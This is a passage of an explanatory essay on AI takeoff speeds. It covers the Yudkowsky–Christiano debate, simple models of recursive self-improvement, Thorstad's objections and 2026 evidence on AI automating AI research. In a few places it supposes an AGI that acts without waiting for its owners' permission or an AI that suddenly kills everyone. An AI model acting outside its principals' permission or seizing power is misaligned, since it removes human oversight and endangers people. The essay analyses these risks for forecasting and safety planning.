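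A society can also delay the use of AI's abilities. Christiano, who generally expects a gradual takeoff, thinks a hard one is very likely if people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. The systems would have kept improving in the meantime, so several years of improvement would take effect at once. A pause that stops AI from improving therefore leaves less room for a sudden jump than one that lets AI improve but forbids people to use it.

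### How quickly could anyone use it?

Even a large jump in ability changes the world suddenly only if people can use it quickly. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this too, but here Yudkowsky stressed delay. Christiano wrote that companies are slow to deploy current AI, that deploying powerful AI will be fast, and that deploying the systems in between will take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky replied that much of the delay comes from regulators and bureaucracies, and that better AI doesn't remove it. For example, flawless machine translation wouldn't abolish the laws that restrict trade and hiring across borders, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes nearly all the time.

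He therefore expects world output to stay close to its trend until an AI appears that doesn't wait for permission. He thinks regulatory delay makes the transition more sudden because it keeps weaker systems from having much effect beforehand. But this requires the extra assumption that AGI will act without permission. An AGI whose owners obey the law would face the same regulators as weaker systems did, and its effects on medicine or housing might take years to arrive.

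Some uses of AGI need hardly any permission. An AI company can put it to work on its own research the afternoon it is invented, a bank can trade with it, and an intelligence agency can use it to break into computers. So a sudden change is easiest to imagine where the work is digital, the owner already controls the machines and nobody has to approve the result.

### A corrected argument

With the missing claims added, the argument becomes:

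1. At the work that matters most, the first working AGI will be far more capable than the best AI available the day before, including unreleased systems, together with the people using it.
2. AGI's owners, or AGI itself, will be able to use that advantage on a large scale before institutions and rivals can respond.
3. So the world will change suddenly soon after somebody invents AGI.

Line 1 implies both of the original premises, so they are no longer necessary. A system that far ahead of everything from the day before would be a distinct invention by almost anyone's standards, and if it beats people who have the best available tools, it certainly beats people who have none. The original premises don't imply line 1, because AGI could have a definite date and a huge advantage over unaided humans and still be only 10% better than the system it replaced.

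## How a transition could be fast without a jump

If AI's ability doubles every three months, it rises sixteenfold in a year, even if no system is much better than the one before it. So someone who rejects the two-premise argument still has to ask how fast a smooth transition could be.

### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Christiano's 2018 essay defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects a similar pattern earlier, with output doubling over eight years before it doubles over two.

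All of this is fast by ordinary standards. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years takes 9% growth a year, and doubling in four takes 19%, roughly twice the rate China sustained during its boom. The one-year doubling could begin as soon as the four-year one ends.

Christiano thinks a slightly worse system will come before AGI and matter almost as much. He therefore expects AI that makes the economy grow by 50% a year to arrive before AI that makes it grow by 100%, probably years before. In his view, weaker systems would already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives. Yudkowsky expects no such acceleration before an AI kills everyone within seconds. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

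Christiano's test can also classify smooth progress as fast. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* applies the test to the sum of human and AI output. Suppose human output stays near 100 and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1 to 100, which, with a little human growth, doubled the total. In this case, though, the four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow by his definition.

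If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 12.5 to 125. Over the previous four years, the total grew by only about an eighth, not counting any growth in human output. This takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, although AI output grew at the same percentage rate throughout.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic output for this purpose at all. Output is a late indicator if the first large effects of AI are inside AI companies, because a company could speed up its own research for a year before its customers produced noticeably more. Christiano's definition is useful for describing how much the world changes before AGI, but a government shouldn't wait for a four-year doubling as its warning.

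### A simple model of feedback

Growth could speed up this much through recursive self-improvement. A commenter on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano suggested a very simple model of it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = h + rA$$

Here *A* is the quality of AI, and *h* is the number of points that human researchers add to it each year. The strength of the feedback is *r*, the number of points a year that AI adds for each point of quality it already has. If *h* is 10, *r* is 0.5 and *A* starts at 0, then after *t* years

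$$A = 20\,(e^{0.5t} - 1)$$

| Years | Quality of AI | Points a year from people | Points a year from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 13 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 128 | 10 | 64 |
| 10 | 2,948 | 10 | 1,474 |

AI's contribution equals the human one when *A* reaches 20, after about 1.4 years. Progress is then twice as fast as it was at the start, and the curve has no jump there or anywhere else. But in the tenth year AI gains nearly 1,170 points, which people alone would have needed 117 years to add.

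Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the same pattern in AI research. Early tools such as Codex speed up the research a little, better ones speed it up more, and systems close to human level do most of it. The early stages therefore take slightly less time than they would without this feedback, and the later stages take much less.

Christiano argues that progress should stay smooth when AI overtakes people at improving AI. AI gets steadily better at doing this work without help, so when it overtakes people, it will be about as fast as they are. If it were much faster, it would have overtaken them earlier. He guessed that people alone double the efficiency of AI roughly every year, that the doubling time would fall to about six months once AI did most of the work, and that later doublings would come faster still. His argument assumes that people start using AI for research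 as soon as it helps.

A sharper break in this model requires a change in *r* itself. Suppose that when *A* is 20, somebody finds a method that raises *r* from 0.5 to 5. Progress immediately rises from 20 points a year to 110. The quality of AI doesn't jump, so AI Impacts' procedure would at first find no discontinuity. But AI would reach 2,948 in about one year instead of more than eight. A takeoff can therefore be hard because progress suddenly speeds up, even without a jump in the quality of AI.

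### Diminishing returns

The commenter called the model nowhere near adequate, and its largest omission is that improvements may get harder to find. In the equation, AI that is twice as good always adds points twice as fast. If we ignore the human contribution, a more general version is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\varphi}$$

where *c* sets the overall speed and φ shows how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. When φ is 1, growth is exponential. When φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as AI improves. When it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and on paper *A* becomes infinite at a finite date.

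Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI improving AI should either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. The general equation makes this less convincing. If φ is 1.1, AI has to become a thousand times better before its percentage growth rate doubles, and if φ is 0.9, the same improvement halves the rate. Any value close to 1 would look like steady exponential growth for a long time, so the law doesn't have to be as exact as Yudkowsky suggested. Nobody has shown, though, that φ will be close to 1 or stay constant.

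The philosopher David Chalmers has in effect defended a φ of at least 1. He argues that more intelligent designers can design proportionately more intelligent systems. His example is the difference between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who designed nothing important. Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example comes from the first days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same relationship will hold after many rounds of improvement.

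Thorstad disputes the strong claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He begins by arguing that the claim's proponents bear the burden of proof. Evidence of fast growth today is not enough, because many things grow explosively for a while and then stop. For example, a 1960 model extrapolated the growth of world population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion.

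Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in America, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research became eighteen times less productive, and they made up for it with far more money and people. Thorstad points out that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove it.

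He is right, but the chip example also shows how growth can continue anyway. Chipmakers had to train and pay every extra researcher. If AI can do the research, a company can add researchers by running more copies, and better AI makes each copy more productive. φ measures whether this outweighs the growing difficulty, and we can't learn its value from the history of human researchers.

Thorstad's third objection is that one slow component can hold up the whole process, as experiments do in science. His fourth is that computing has physical constraints. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much energy, and factories cost billions of dollars and take time to build. These are good reasons to doubt that growth will continue forever, or that hardware will improve a thousandfold overnight, but weaker reasons to doubt a few years of very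 fast software progress on existing chips.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale, however. In chess, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady gain in Elo is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad also asked for a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's task lengths are now a reasonable candidate, although the tasks mostly involve software and similar work.

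Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. This concession is important because a hard takeoff requires only that AI get far enough beyond people, quickly enough, that nobody else can respond. That doesn't require infinite intelligence or even a thousandfold gain.

### AI research by AI in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to estimate the strength of this feedback. It examines whether AI could reach self-sustaining acceleration, where progress keeps accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. Fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because automated researchers could also run into diminishing returns.

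In their model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- **How much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises.** They estimate this at about 1, because both had been roughly tripling each year.
- **How much research effort rises when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.** Almost no direct evidence exists.
- **How many points AI gains from more efficient algorithms.** They estimate about 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

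Acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1, which requires each additional point on the index to make AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives a loop strength of just under 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself.

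With a loop of that strength, an initial improvement would lead to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. Progress could be much faster than people alone would have made it and still not run away.

The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic and is based on its staff's impressions. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Engineering is also only part of research. In a METR survey of technical workers, the reported gain was 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points would average only about 4% per point.

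But 9% is an average over sixteen points, and the benefit has probably been rising. Suppose, hypothetically, that engineers became only 20% more productive over the first eight points and gained the rest over the last eight. The recent gain would then be about 15% a point, almost exactly the threshold. So we can't tell from the average whether the loop is too weak now. Cunningham and colleagues say their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

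Most of the other evidence also comes from the companies:

| Finding | Whose figure |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's own |
| Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025 | Anthropic's own |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February | Anthropic's own, with ratings by its own models |
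| The share of research computing power used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI's own |
| The median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI's own |

The first two findings are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also describes a gradual change in how the company's staff work. They wrote their own code at first, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later let agents edit whole files. The third is in Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development and covers work that Claude leads under human supervision.

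These figures measure AI use more than research speed. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same result. If the 26% of research that Claude leads took no time, and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because its work takes time and people have to check it.

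The software developer Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's spending figure stayed at about $150 a day from June into July and then roughly quadrupled by late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a model only slightly above the capability trend produced a sudden change in use, although higher spending doesn't prove that researchers discovered more.

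Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might soon fade. Computing power may be the bottleneck, because about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. Local opposition could limit the supply of computing power, and it stopped at least twenty American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Some improvements also have little room to continue. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become only twice as efficient. The acceleration could also be limited to work that machines can check easily, such as mathematics and coding. Christiano's test would then show little, because most of the economy would be growing at its usual pace.

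Higher output could strengthen the loop by paying for more research. Tom Davidson and colleagues add this effect in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their main estimate, partly because it works more slowly, so their threshold may be too demanding over a period of years.

Forecasts vary widely. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) gave 8%. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. His position lets him see more than most outsiders, but it also gives him an interest in the answer. The newest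 forecast is more aggressive. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Twenty-two people published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* in September 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their involvement shows that an intelligence explosion is now a serious concern for people who run AI research, as well as for people outside it, but it is not evidence that one will happen.

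### What smoothness changes in practice

If the rise is smooth, people can track AI's share of the work of improving AI before AGI arrives. In the simple model, that share reaches half after 1.4 years and nine-tenths after 4.6 years, a gap of more than three years. If *r* is 5 instead of 0.5, the gap is less than four months. A jump caused by a new method might give no such warning, because AI's share could still be low the day before the jump.

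Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI changes this quickly. They suggest deciding in advance which observations should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI being able to complete software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They note that AI companies are in the best position to measure how much of their research is automated, so outsiders depend on what the companies report.

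For rivals, smooth progress can be as bad as a jump. A company that stays six months behind has half the leader's ability if ability doubles every six months, but only a sixty-fourth if it doubles every month, even though neither company has made a jump. If the leader can use its better AI to speed up its own research, the six-month delay may grow too. A jump that comes from one simple idea might be easier to match, since a rival who learns the idea can use it on its own computers. A lead built from thousands of small improvements and a larger data centre would be much harder to copy.

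The clearest advantage of a smooth rise is the chance to test supervision methods on weaker systems first, and perhaps to use those systems to help supervise the next. After a large jump, the older systems may be too different from the new one for those tests to be informative, and too weak to help supervise it. But this advantage also depends on speed. If a careful safety study takes two months and ability doubles every two weeks, the newest system is about sixteen times as capable as the one studied when the study ends.

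*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well than a fast one, but not safer in every way. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI would cause large economic and social changes before the most dangerous systems existed. Governments would have more experience with AI by then, but they might also be dealing with mass unemployment or an arms race. A company could use the extra months to study its systems or to build the next one sooner, and competition would push it to build.
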